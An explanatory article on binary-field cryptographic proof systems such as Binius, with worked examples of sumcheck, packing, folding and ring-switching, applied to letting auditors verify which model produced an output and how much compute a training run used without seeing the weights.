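# Binary-field proof systems for verifying claims about AI training and model outputs without revealing weights

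## What an auditor wants proved, and the concepts a proof relies on

A cryptographic proof of computation is a file that lets one party check that another ran a stated computation correctly, without repeating the computation and, in many designs, without seeing all of the data used in it. Cryptographers first built such proofs for general programs, and *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) extended them to neural networks, for clients who rent a model in the cloud from a "lazy" provider that saves money by running a simpler one. These proofs turn the computation into equations between numbers, so the designer has to pick a number system. Most designs for AI use the integers modulo a prime. A smaller group, which includes Binius, uses binary fields, where numbers are strings of bits and addition is the XOR operation that every processor performs. The choice affects the resources a proof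 requires and the mistakes a designer can make.

Training a model produces billions of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Suppose a company keeps its model's weights secret, publishes good results on a safety evaluation, and sells access to the model. An auditor wants to know whether customers now get the model that passed the evaluation. The auditor can send prompts and read the replies, but can't confirm that the evaluated weights produced them. Later the company declares that its newest training run stayed under the number of arithmetic operations above which a law would impose extra duties. Again the auditor has only the company's word. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dishonest provider can make up the outputs or the scores.

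The company, which makes the proof, is called the prover, and the auditor, who checks it, is called the verifier.

### Three kinds of claim

The company in this example could try to prove three rather different things.

| Claim | What the auditor sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| This committed model gave this output | A short value that fixes the weights; the prompt; the output | The weights and all intermediate values |
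| This committed procedure and data gave these weights | Short values that fix the data, the starting weights, the training program and the final weights | The data and the weights, sometimes the architecture too |
| This run used this much compute | A declared total or ceiling, with the same short values | The same, and the step-by-step record of the run |

A provider can save money by lying about which model produced an output. It can bill for the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, and serve the one with 70 billion, or serve the large one with its weights rounded more coarsely. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies a harder case, in which the provider saves money by swapping models on only a small share of requests, leaving most replies unchanged. An auditor can look for substitution using statistics on the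 replies, but honest providers also differ in how they run the same model, and an audit that compares them all with one reference installation mistakes those differences for fraud. *API-TAIL* therefore limits the false-alarm rate to 10% for each honest provider. With a cryptographic proof of the kind Ghodsi and colleagues describe, a correct result always passes.

The model a company evaluates sometimes differs from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LM Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers then noticed that the version competing there differed from the one Meta had released. The Decoder (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Testers could notice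 the difference because anyone could download the released Maverick. They would have had much less evidence if its weights had been secret.

The second claim is about how the model was trained. A developer might gain by hiding that it trained on data it had promised to exclude, or that it skipped a filter. This claim is easy to confuse with a weaker one about how well the finished model performs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a "proof of training" in which the trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks test sequences, and the trainer proves how well the committed model does on them. The attraction is that the work needed does not depend on how long the training took. But the proof covers only the finished weights, so a developer who trained on forbidden data could pass. An auditor therefore has to check what such a system proves rather than rely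 on its name.

Compute claims matter because regulators use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The EU AI Act sets a threshold at about 10^25 floating-point operations, and a US executive order set one at 10^26 until it was revoked in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), point out that both regimes rely on developers' own reports. A developer just above a threshold gains by reporting a figure just below it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. As Anthropic's chief science officer, he is in a position to know, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

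The compute claim poses two difficulties apart from the cryptography. The first is defining training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pre-training, the first stage, made up 90 to 99% of the total when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that developers now also use large amounts of compute for generating synthetic data, for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and for later training for reasoning. A provable statement has to list which of these count. The second difficulty is that a proof about a declared run covers only that run and can't rule out another one in a different building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the accuracy of declared uses of compute and the absence of undeclared ones as separate goals. Checking for undeclared uses means accounting for known data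 centers and finding hidden ones.

### Commitments and Merkle trees

All three claims mention a "committed" model, procedure or data set. A commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data so that its owner cannot change the data later. It is usually made with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of, say, 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. In the scheme of South and colleagues, every evaluation result comes with a hash of the weights, written H(W), and a proof that weights with this hash produced the result. A customer who later receives a reply with its own proof compares the hash in that proof with the one from the evaluation, and if they match, the evaluated model produced the reply.

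A hash of the data alone commits the prover to the data but does not hide it perfectly, since someone who guesses the data can hash the guess and compare. A prover who needs secrecy mixes random bits into the data before hashing.

If a prover hashes a whole model into one string, it has to show all the weights for a verifier to check one. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose the data come in eight blocks. The prover hashes each block, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, then two, then one. The last value, the root, is the commitment. To show later that the third block belongs to it, the prover sends that block and three hashes, one each for the fourth block, the first pair and the second half. The verifier recomputes the path up to the root and checks that the result matches the commitment. With a billion blocks, the prover sends about 30 hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues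 propose that a trainer publish, before training starts, one hash that combines the architecture, the Merkle root of the data set and the Merkle root of the starting weights. The trainer could then reveal a single batch of data without exposing the rest.

A commitment only fixes the data, so a provider could commit to a cheaper model from the start and honestly prove that every reply came from it. The auditor therefore needs a commitment from a trustworthy source, such as the evaluation itself. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) relies on a registry that publishes the commitment with the model release, and warns auditors never to take it from the server whose replies they are checking.

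### Witness, constraints and succinct proofs

Consider a toy model with two secret weights, u = 3 and v = 4. On the input (2, 1) it computes 2u + v, and the provider claims that the output is 10. To prepare a proof, the provider writes down every intermediate value, here only s = 6, and the equations that must hold, s = 2u and s + v = 10. The equations are the constraints. The hidden values that satisfy them, here u = 3, v = 4 and s = 6, are the witness.

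Many other witnesses satisfy these constraints. For example, the weights 5 and 0 also give 10. Proving only that some weights give this output therefore establishes very little, so the constraints must also tie u and v to the commitment. South and colleagues make the same distinction for full-size models. A research group supporting a published benchmark score need only prove that a model with that score exists, while a company serving customers must also prove that it is using that model.

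Real witnesses are very large. Solberg counts about 6 × 10^11 values in the witness for running one sequence of 16,384 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) through a model with 32 billion parameters. If the auditor had to read all of them, nothing in the witness would stay secret and the auditor would save little work. A succinct proof, or SNARK, is much smaller than the computation behind it and much faster to check, but producing it takes the prover far more work than running the model.

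The prover can do that work later, an approach South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". The provider sends the reply at once, stores the witness or the data needed to rebuild it, and makes the proof afterwards. The auditor can also demand proofs for only a random sample of past replies. If a provider swaps models on 5% of requests, then 60 random challenges include at least one swapped reply with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Sampling falls far short of guaranteeing every reply, but the provider has to make only 60 proofs.

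### Arithmetic modulo a prime, and arithmetic on bits

Constraints need exact arithmetic, so proof systems use fields. A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) that obey the usual rules. The floating-point numbers that graphics processors use are a poor fit, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms.

The integers modulo 7 are a small example of a finite field. The elements are 0 to 6, and after each operation we keep only the remainder on division by 7. So 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 leaves 2, and 3 × 5 = 1, because 15 leaves 1. Division works too. Since 3 × 5 = 1, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5, so 6 / 3 becomes 6 × 5 = 30, which leaves 2. The same construction works for every prime and produces a prime field. Its arithmetic agrees with that of ordinary integers as long as the numbers stay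 below the prime.

Arithmetic modulo a prime stops matching integer arithmetic when values are too large for the prime. No integer u satisfies 5u = 1, but u = 3 does modulo 7, so a prover could satisfy a constraint that should be impossible. Ghodsi and colleagues avoided this by choosing a prime, 2^61 − 1, large enough to hold every value in the network.

The smallest field has two elements, 0 and 1, with arithmetic modulo 2. Since 1 + 1 = 0, addition is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. Multiplication is AND, which gives 1 when both are. LambdaClass' *SNARKs on binary fields* explains how to build larger fields from this one. Each string of bits represents a polynomial whose coefficients are 0 or 1, so 3, in binary 11, becomes x + 1, and 5, in binary 101, becomes x² + 1. Adding two elements means adding their coefficients modulo 2, which is XOR on each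 pair of bits. Multiplying them means multiplying the polynomials, again with coefficients modulo 2, then dividing the product by a fixed polynomial that cannot be factored and keeping the remainder, so that the strings stay the same length. The fixed polynomial has the same role as the prime in a prime field. For example, x³ + x + 1 gives a field of eight elements.

Addition and multiplication give different results in a binary field than they do with integers. Addition is XOR, so 3 + 1 is 11 XOR 01, which is 10, or 2. Multiplication treats the bits as polynomial coefficients, so 3 × 3 is (x + 1)(x + 1) = x² + 2x + 1. Because 2 = 0 in the field, this reduces to x² + 1, or 5.

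| | Ordinary integers | Modulo 7 | Binary field of eight elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 + 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 2 | 5 |

Modulo 7, the sums in the table are right and only 9 comes out wrong, because it is too big. A larger prime would fix that. In the binary field, the sums themselves are wrong, and a larger binary field wouldn't help, because any element added to itself still gives 0. Binary-field addition has no carries, so to prove that 3 + 1 = 4, the prover has to write the carries as extra constraints. The lowest bits, 1 and 1, give 1 XOR 1 = 0 and a carry of 1 AND 1 = 1. The next bits, 1 and 0, together with that carry, give 0 and another carry, which becomes the third bit. The result is 100, or 4.

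Proofs about AI involve both integer arithmetic and bit operations. A neural network rewritten in exact integers consists mostly of integer multiplications and additions, for which binary fields seem poorly suited. But LambdaClass points out that ordinary hash functions consist largely of bit operations, and that a proof system over a 256-bit field has to use a whole 256-bit element to represent a single bit.

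### Sumcheck, random challenges and soundness error

Many proof systems, over both prime and binary fields, rely on sumcheck to let an auditor check billions of constraints without reading them. Sumcheck is a protocol that reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about one random point. It needs the data in the form of a polynomial. For example, a list of two weights, 3 and 5, becomes 3 + 2x, which equals 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1 and also has values elsewhere, such as 23 at x = 10. A list of 2^n entries takes n variables, so four entries take two. The polynomial has degree one in each variable and is called the multilinear extension of the list.

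Suppose the prover claims that g(a, b, c) = 2a + ab + 3bc sums to 16 over all eight ways of setting a, b and c to 0 or 1. (The eight values are 0, 0, 0, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 6.) Both parties compute modulo 101.

1. The prover sends 10a + 3, the sum over b and c with a left open. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claim: 3 + 13 = 16. The verifier then draws a random number, say 5, and puts it in for a. The claim is now that the remaining sum equals 53.
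2. With a = 5, the prover sends 13b + 20. The verifier checks that 20 + 33 = 53 and draws 4 for b. The claimed sum is now 72.
3. The prover sends 12c + 30. The verifier checks that 30 + 42 = 72 and draws 9 for c, which gives 138, or 37 modulo 101. The verifier now works out g(5, 4, 9) directly, also gets 37, and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims 20 instead of 16. The honest first message, 10a + 3, would fail the check, so the prover has to send something else whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 20, such as 14a + 3. These two lines meet only at a = 0. For any other draw, the prover enters the next round with another false claim to defend. At a = 5, for example, it must defend 73, when the true value is 53. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so at most one of the 101 possible draws in each round lets the prover get away with the false claim. Over three rounds, its chance of success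 is at most 3 in 101.

This chance is the soundness error, the probability that a false claim passes. For n variables and degree d in each, Ghodsi and colleagues give it as nd/p, where p is the size of the field. A sum over 30 variables has more than a billion terms, but the verifier goes through only 30 rounds. The bound is useless in a field of two elements and too weak in a 31-bit field, because the verifier has too few values to draw from. Designers therefore keep the data in the small field and draw the random challenges from an extension field, a larger field that contains it. Solberg keeps the model's data in a 31-bit prime field and draws the sumcheck challenges from a field of about 2^124 elements. Binary-field systems also have to draw their challenges from an extension field.

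If the witness is honest, the left side of every constraint minus its right side is zero. To check this, the verifier draws a few random numbers, from which both parties derive a multiplier for each constraint. The prover then uses sumcheck to show that the differences, weighted by these multipliers, add up to zero. If even one constraint is violated, the total is nonzero with overwhelming probability. Matrix products, which make up most of a neural network's computation, are already sums, so sumcheck applies to them directly.

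Keeping the weights secret changes the last step of sumcheck, where the verifier needs the value at a random point of a polynomial that contains the weights. In SafetyNets the client knew the weights and computed the value. An auditor who does not know them needs the prover to supply the value, with evidence that it agrees with the commitment. A polynomial commitment scheme makes this possible, and much of the difference in speed and size between proof systems comes from the scheme they use.

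### Doing without a live verifier

In sumcheck, the prover must send each message before learning the next challenge. A prover who knew that the verifier would draw 0 for a could have sent 14a + 3 without being caught. A live verifier enforces this order by waiting for each message before drawing the next challenge. But a live exchange convinces only the verifier who took part in it, so an auditor who wants to examine last month's replies would have to repeat the whole exchange for each one.

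The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the need for a live verifier. The prover hashes everything sent so far and uses the result as the next challenge. Since nobody can predict the hash, the prover still cannot know a challenge before settling on the message that comes before it. Anyone who receives the finished file can recompute the hashes and run the verifier's checks at any later time. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses the transform to turn an interactive proof about a language model into a single file.

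The drawback is that a cheating prover can now retry without the auditor knowing. If a challenge is unfavourable, the prover changes the message slightly and hashes again to get a new one. Solberg states that with a soundness error of ε per attempt, a prover who computes Q hashes succeeds with probability at most about Qε. SafetyNets had an error below 2^-30, about one in a billion, which is ample when a live client would break off after the first failure but gives very little protection against a prover who can compute a billion hashes. The usual target is therefore 100 bits or more, meaning an error of at most 2^-100.

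### Zero knowledge

Nothing described so far keeps the weights secret. In the sumcheck example, the verifier learned that the polynomial equals 37 at one point. If the coefficients had been secret weights, that would be one equation about them, and the verifier could collect more equations from further proofs. A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Designers achieve this by using randomness to mask every value the verifier sees. Zero-knowledge is separate from soundness and succinctness. Sable, for example, is sound, but Solberg states that it is not zero-knowledge.

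A proof that reveals "nothing beyond the truth of the claim" still reveals the claim itself. If the claim includes the model's outputs on a benchmark, a competitor can train a copy on those outputs. South and colleagues address this risk with a further proof that reveals only the final score, though their system still reveals the general type of architecture. *NanoZK* (2026) states that its proofs hide the weights from the auditor but do not hide the user's prompt from the provider, who reads it just as any other cloud service would.

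### What to ask of a proof

An auditor who receives a proof file should first write down the exact claim, including the source of every commitment in it, and then ask the following questions.

1. How did the prover make the proof, and which checks does the auditor run on it?
2. Which field do the constraints use, and what guarantees that they still describe integer arithmetic, given wrap-around in a prime field and missing carries in a binary one?
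3. For an output: is the function in the proof the one the provider serves, and does the proof cover the whole reply? Solberg makes the stopping rule part of the claim, because otherwise a provider could cut an answer short and prove the stump.
4. For a training run: does the proof cover every step or a sample, which operations count, and what connects the record to real chips? Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a trainer who produces all the commitments alone could invent a consistent record of computations that never happened.
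5. What does the proof cost, in time and hardware, for a model of the size in question?
6. How many bits of soundness does the whole system have once Fiat–Shamir is in place, and on what assumptions?
7. What does one proof reveal about the weights, and what do ten thousand proofs of the same model reveal together?

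## How a binary-field proof is made and checked

In a binary-field system, the prover turns a computation on bits into a file of hashes and field elements in six steps.

1. Write the computation as constraints on bits or on 64-bit words, run it, and record the witness.
2. Pack the witness bits into larger field elements, for example 128 bits to an element.
3. Encode the packed list with an error-correcting code. This makes the list longer, so that changing any of the data changes a large share of the encoded list.
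4. Build a Merkle tree over the encoded list and publish its root as the commitment.
5. Run sumcheck on the constraints, which leaves a claim about the value of the witness polynomial at one random point.
6. Prove that the committed data have that value there. Cryptographers call this opening the commitment.

The auditor recomputes the challenges from the messages in the file, checks each round of sumcheck, and checks a limited number of positions in the encoded list against the Merkle root. Many prime-field systems use similar steps. Binary-field systems differ mainly in packing, encoding and opening, because the usual methods for encoding and opening depend on properties that binary fields lack.

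### Towers of binary fields

Binius uses a tower, which is a series of fields, each contained in the next, with elements of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 bits. These lengths are easier for a computer to handle than the three bits per element of an eight-element field. In *Polylogarithmic Proofs for Multilinears over Binary Towers*, Diamond and Posen build their tower with a construction that Wiedemann published in 1988.

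The bottom field contains only 0 and 1. An element of the two-bit field has the form a + bX, where a and b are bits and X is a new element with X² = X + 1. We can write the two bits as a binary number, which labels the elements 0, 1, 2 and 3, where 2 stands for X and 3 for X + 1. Addition is XOR. Multiplying by 0 or 1 works as usual, and the other products are 2 × 2 = 3, 2 × 3 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 2. A four-bit element has the form a + bY, where a and b are two-bit elements and Y² = XY + 1. Each higher level joins two elements of the level below in the same way.

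Because the fields are nested, the same 128 bits in memory can be read in several ways. In *a Hardware-Optimized SNARK*, Posen shows one string as a single 128-bit element, as four 32-bit elements, as sixteen 8-bit elements and as 128 separate bits. Switching between these takes no computation. Multiplying a large element by a small one takes little computation. Multiplying a 128-bit element by a single bit gives either the same element or zero, and multiplying it by an 8-bit element multiplies each of its sixteen bytes separately. Squaring also takes little computation, because 2 = 0 in a binary field and so the middle term of (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² disappears.

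A prime field contains no smaller field, so if the prime has 31 bits, the smallest unit a constraint can work with is a 31-bit element.

### What one bit costs

Embedding overhead is the space wasted by storing a small value in a full-sized field element. The table shows the storage for single bits before any encoding.

| | 256-bit prime field | 31-bit prime field | Binary field, packed |
|---|---|---|---|
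| One bit | 256 bits | 31 bits | 1 bit |
| A 64-bit word, stored bit by bit | 16,384 bits | 1,984 bits | 64 bits |
| The 2,328 one-bit entries in a row of Plonky3's Keccak table | 595,968 bits | 72,168 bits | 2,328 bits |

Keccak is a standard hash function. Plonky3, a prime-field proof system, lays out each run of Keccak's core function as a table of 24 rows. Computers store a 31-bit element in 32 bits, so Posen puts the storage overhead at up to 32 times, which occurs when an element holds a single bit. Each row also has 404 entries of 16 bits, which waste only half their space, so the overhead for the whole row is about ten times.

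The 256-bit column also needs a qualification. Vitalik Buterin's *Binius* (2024) explains that elliptic-curve SNARKs need numbers of that size to be secure. But Posen notes that these SNARKs' commitment schemes can, "with caveats", commit to small values faster than to large ones, so the prover's time doesn't grow by the full factor of 256.

A 31-bit element could hold 31 bits as one integer, but constraints can only add and multiply whole elements. If a constraint needs just the seventh bit, the prover has to split the integer into bits, each of which again takes up a whole element.

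Binary fields don't remove the overhead by themselves. Random challenges have to come from a large field, usually a 128-bit one, and a prover who stored each witness bit in a 128-bit element would waste more space than Plonky3 does. *Embedding Inner Products* says this approach generally takes d times the memory and d² times the computation, where d is the ratio between the sizes of the two fields. *Ring-Switching*, an explainer for engineers, also describes a security problem. A commitment made this way doesn't force the stored elements to be bits, so a cheating prover could use other values.

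### Packing, encoding and committing

Packing solves both problems. Suppose the prover packs a four-bit witness into two elements of the two-bit field, 01 and 11, which can also be written as 1 and 3. The packed list takes up exactly as much space as the bits, and it can't hold anything but bits, since every element of the two-bit field is a pair of them. A prime-field prover could write 5 where a bit belongs, so the constraints have to include b × b = b for every bit b, which only 0 and 1 satisfy.

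The usual error-correcting code is the Reed–Solomon code, which treats the list as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at more points than the list has entries. Here the polynomial is 1 + 3x, and its values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 form the codeword 1, 2, 0, 3. The packed list 1, 2 would instead give the codeword 1, 3, 2, 0, which differs in three of the four positions because two different lines meet in at most one point. A similar rule holds for polynomials of higher degree: if k entries become n values, the codewords of two different lists differ in at least n − k + 1 positions. When the code doubles the length of the list, any change to the data therefore changes more than half of the codeword, and an auditor who checks a few random positions will probably notice.

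Evaluating the polynomial point by point would take far too long, since a list of 2^20 elements and twice as many points would require about two trillion multiplications. Prime-field systems use a fast method, the number-theoretic transform, which needs a power-of-two number of points that are all powers of a single element. A binary field has no such set of any useful size, because its number of nonzero elements, 2^k − 1, is odd.

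Diamond and Posen use an additive transform that Lin, Chung and Han published in 2014. It evaluates the polynomial at a set of points closed under addition, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3 above, and uses a special basis for the polynomial instead of the usual powers of x. The transform first repeats the list, here giving 1, 3, 1, 3, and then works on pairs. In each pair, it multiplies the second entry by a fixed constant, adds the product to the first entry, and then adds the new first entry to the second. With constants 0 and 2, the first pair becomes 1, 2 and the second becomes 0, 3, which gives the same codeword as before. A list of 2^20 elements takes 20 rounds of about a million pairs each, or 21 million multiplications in total.

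The prover then hashes the codeword into a Merkle tree. A witness usually consists of many lists of different lengths. According to Ulvetanna's documentation, the original Binius code sorts these lists by size and joins them into one. It then pads the end with zeros up to the next power of two, which can nearly double the length, and commits to the result once.

### Checking the constraints

Over single bits, AND is multiplication, so "c is the AND of a and b" becomes ab + c = 0 (adding c is the same as subtracting it). An XOR needs no constraint of its own. If a list is the XOR of two others, its multilinear extension is the sum of theirs, so the verifier can get its value at any point by adding their values there.

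A computation with a million ANDs gives a million expressions ab + c, all of which should be zero. Just adding them up would be a poor test because 1 + 1 = 0 in a binary field, so any two errors would cancel. Multiplying each expression by a different random multiplier before adding makes such cancellation unlikely. From two random numbers r and s, the parties derive four multipliers, (1 + r)(1 + s), r(1 + s), (1 + r)s and rs, and each further random number doubles the number of multipliers. Twenty random numbers from the 128-bit field are enough for a million expressions. Cryptographers call sumcheck with these multipliers a zerocheck.

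At the end, the prover gives the values of a, b and c at one random point and opens the commitment to back them up.

### Folding the codeword

To open the commitment, the prover repeatedly folds the codeword to half its length, using a new random challenge each time. The folding method comes from FRI, a protocol that Ben-Sasson, Bentov, Horesh and Riabzev published in 2018 for showing that a committed list is close to a valid codeword.

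In the example, the codeword is 1, 2, 0, 3. Suppose the challenge is 2.

- The first pair, 1 and 2, holds the values at 0 and 1. The slope of the line through them is 1 + 2 = 3, and its value at 0 is 1. The prover mixes these two coefficients with the weights 1 + 2 and 2, and gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 3 + 1 = 2.
- The other pair, 0 and 3, holds the values at 2 and 3. The slope is again 3 and the value at 0 is 0 + 2 × 3 = 1, so the result is again 2.

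Both pairs give 2, as they must if all four values lie on one line. Folding the codeword also evaluates the committed polynomial at the challenge, which gives the value the verifier needs. The multilinear extension of the packed list 1, 3 is 1 + 2x, since 3 − 1 is 2 in this field, and at the challenge x = 2 it equals 1 + 3 = 2.

The verifier opens one pair with its Merkle paths, repeats the calculation, and compares the result with what the prover sent. If the prover had committed to 1, 2, 0, 0 instead, the last pair would fold to 0, and a verifier who opened that pair would reject. With a longer list, the prover commits to every folded version, and the verifier follows several random positions through all of them. The number of positions it needs depends on what mathematicians can prove about lists that are close to a codeword but aren't one.

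The sumcheck on the constraints has already fixed the point at which the verifier needs a value, but the folding challenges can't be set to that point because the prover must not know them in advance. BaseFold, a prime-field scheme by Zeilberger, Chen and Fisch (2023), solved this by running another sumcheck alongside the folding, with the same challenges. This second sumcheck turns the claim about the fixed point into a claim about the point that the folding challenges define. Diamond and Posen adopted this method for binary fields.

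### Binius and the commitment scheme of 2024

Posen lists the original FRI and STARK protocols among the early uses of binary fields in proof systems. (A STARK is a proof system that relies only on hash functions and needs no trusted setup.) Later STARK designs moved to prime fields, using primes such as the 64-bit Goldilocks prime or the 31-bit Mersenne prime. Diamond and Posen returned to binary fields in 2023 with Binius, which they developed at Ulvetanna, a hardware company now called Irreducible. In a 2024 talk at Stanford, Posen described Binius's main innovation as a commitment scheme in which committing to single bits takes no more work than committing to the same amount of data in larger elements.

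That first scheme follows an earlier one called Brakedown and arranges the data in a grid. The prover packs and encodes every row, then builds a Merkle tree over the columns. To open the commitment, the prover multiplies each row by a multiplier derived from the random point, adds up the results, and sends the combined row in full. The verifier encodes this row, opens some random columns, and checks that each column, combined with the same multipliers, gives the matching entry of the encoded row. The method is simple and fast for the prover, but the proof size grows with the square root of the data size. For 8 billion one-byte weights, about 2^36 bits, a square grid has 2^18 columns, and the combined row alone takes up 4 megabytes at 128 bits per entry.

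Binius also came with tools for writing constraints. Posen's slides mention checks adapted from the earlier systems HyperPlonk and Lasso, and a new method for proving that one list is a shifted copy of another. This method matters for hash functions because they repeatedly shift and rotate words.

In 2024 Diamond and Posen replaced the grid with the folding procedure and kept the rest of Binius. FRI on a prime field merges the points x and −x by squaring them, but this fails in a binary field, where x and −x are the same element. A map such as x² + x works because it gives the same result for x and x + 1. The original FRI paper allowed many maps of this kind, but if they are chosen arbitrarily, the last folded value has a complicated relation to the data. Diamond and Posen chose the maps that match the additive transform, which makes the last value the multilinear extension of the data at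 the folding challenges, as in the example above. The prover can also fold the transform's output without rearranging it.

The new scheme made proofs about ten times smaller for very large data. The prover packs the 2^36 bits of weights into 2^29 elements and folds them 29 times. Each position the verifier follows adds 29 short steps to the proof rather than a share of a 4-megabyte row.

In the version for packed bits, however, opening took more work as the field got smaller, even with the same total amount of data, although committing took the same work for any small field. Diamond and Posen first addressed this with a hybrid of the grid and the folding. Later systems use ring-switching instead.

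### Ring-switching

Sumcheck on bit constraints ends with a claim about a list of single bits, but the prover has committed to a list of packed elements. Ring-switching turns that claim into one about the packed list, so the prover can open the commitment using any scheme for the large field.

The packed list 1, 3 is 01, 11 in binary, so its low bits form the list 1, 1 and its high bits form the list 0, 1. Suppose the verifier needs the values of these two lists' extensions at the point 3. The extension is the constant 1 for the low bits and x for the high bits, so the prover sends 1 and 3. To check them, the verifier writes each value as a column of bits.

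| | Value for the low bits (1) | Value for the high bits (3) | Row read as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low bit of the value | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| High bit of the value | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Read across with the left column as the low bit, the rows are 3 and 2, and the verifier can express both as sums over the packed list. An extension at the point 3 gives the first entry of a list the weight 1 + 3 = 2 and the second entry the weight 3. In binary these weights are 10 and 11. Their low bits, 0 and 1, select only the second packed element, which is 3, the value of the first row. Their high bits, 1 and 1, select both elements, and 1 + 3 = 2, the value of the second row. The rows are therefore claims about the packed list, and a prover who sent wrong values for the bits would have to prove a false claim about the packed elements.

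In a full-sized system, the grid has 128 rows and 128 columns and takes up 2 kilobytes. The verifier combines the row claims with random multipliers, and one more sumcheck reduces them to a claim about the packed polynomial's value at a single point. This step makes the proof slightly longer, but the commitment stays as small as the data.

Packing needs a small field inside a larger one and a fixed way to write each large element as a string of small ones. *Ring-Switching* names the Goldilocks prime field as a possible small field, so its statement that packing works only in binary towers is too strong. Binary fields are special because the small field can have one-bit elements, whereas with Goldilocks the elements can be no smaller than 64 bits.

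### Binius64 and constraints on whole words

The original Binius lets a designer choose among many field sizes. Its successor, binius-zk's *Binius64*, is simpler and works on 64-bit words, the unit that ordinary processors handle. A constraint in Binius64 can refer to a word together with a shift, so the prover never has to store the shifted word separately.

In this example, the two words are x = 11 and y = 12, and z = (x XOR (y >> 1)) AND (y XOR (x << 1)), where >> 1 and << 1 shift a word right and left by one place. The table shows the last five bits of each word, and all the others are zero.

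| Word | Bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x | 01011 | 11 |
| y shifted right | 00110 | 6 |
| XOR of these two | 01101 | 13 |
| y | 01100 | 12 |
| x shifted left | 10110 | 22 |
| XOR of these two | 11010 | 26 |
| z, the AND of 13 and 26 | 01000 | 8 |

In Binius64 this is one constraint with five references: x and right-shifted y on one side of the AND, y and left-shifted x on the other, and z as the result. The witness contains x, y and z, but not the intermediate values 6, 13, 22 and 26.

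To express the same step bit by bit, the designer has to write 64 constraints, one for each position, with about 320 references to single bits in total. For bit 3, counting from 0 on the right, the constraint is z₃ = (x₃ ⊕ y₄) AND (y₃ ⊕ x₂), where ⊕ stands for XOR. Both XORs are 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, so z₃ = 1.

The step needs more constraints in a prime field, because XOR is no longer addition. For two bits u and v, the XOR is u + v − 2uv, which contains a multiplication. If each constraint may contain one multiplication, the 64 ANDs need 64 constraints and the XORs need another 126. Two of the 128 XORs need no constraint because the shift moved in a zero. The prover must also show that each bit of x and y is 0 or 1.

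| | Binius64 | Binary field, bit by bit | 31-bit prime field, bit by bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints for the step | 1 | 64 | 190 |
| Checks that inputs are bits | none | none | 128 |
| Values in the witness | 3 words | 192 bits | 318 elements |
| Size of the witness | 192 bits | 192 bits | about 10,000 bits |

Designers of prime-field systems can lower these counts with lookup tables, or with constraints that allow several multiplications at once. The last column shows the counts without these techniques, so a good system's counts would be lower.

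The 64-fold reduction in constraint complexity that binius-zk describes shortens the description of which value goes where, which both parties have to process. The witness is still as large as it would be bit by bit in a binary field, and the prover still has to show that the AND is right in all 64 positions. In binius-zk's example, a proof about the SHA-512 hash of a message of up to 65,536 bytes, the witness has about a million words and the system checks about a million AND constraints. Working bit by bit would require 67 million AND constraints. The example also lists one constraint for integer multiplication, a type that matters much more for neural networks than for hashing.

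### Flock and BinarySpartan

Binius64 accepts any circuit on 64-bit words. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) is less general and proves many runs of one fixed circuit, such as a hash function that a system evaluates a million times. Each constraint requires the AND of two XORs of witness bits to equal another XOR of witness bits. This format, called R1CS, keeps the witness small because the witness omits intermediate XORs.

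The proof then has two main parts. A zerocheck shows that, for three long lists of bits a, b and c, each entry of c is the AND of the matching entries of a and b. A lincheck shows that a, b and c are the right XORs of the committed witness. Every run uses the same circuit, so the verifier has to process the pattern of XORs only once, even for millions of runs. Rothblum explains that batching also removes the machinery that general systems need for memory and for connecting distant parts of a circuit.

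Most of the remaining work is in the zerocheck. In its first round, which is the longest, the entries of a, b and c are still bits, so multiplying them takes only an AND. After the verifier's first random challenge, the entries become 128-bit elements. Each later round is half as long as the one before, but its multiplications are on these larger elements. Flock's main technical contribution is a faster zerocheck for lists of bits. In *Efficient SNARKs for Boolean Circuits via Sumcheck over Tower Fields*, Liu and Zhang (2025) had earlier worked on the same problem for general Boolean circuits, also with a commitment no larger than the original bits.

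Flock can prove individual hashes, chains of hashes and Merkle paths. A developer could use these proofs to show that a batch of training data belongs to a committed data set. Proving the training itself would need its own circuit.

*BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) adapts Spartan to binary fields. Spartan is a proof system for R1CS that works with any commitment scheme for multilinear polynomials. Setty combined it with ring-switching and Ligerito, a commitment scheme that Novakovic and Angeris published in 2025. According to *Understanding Ligerito*, the scheme leaves the choice of field and error-correcting code open, and its proof size grows slightly more slowly than the square of the logarithm of the data size.

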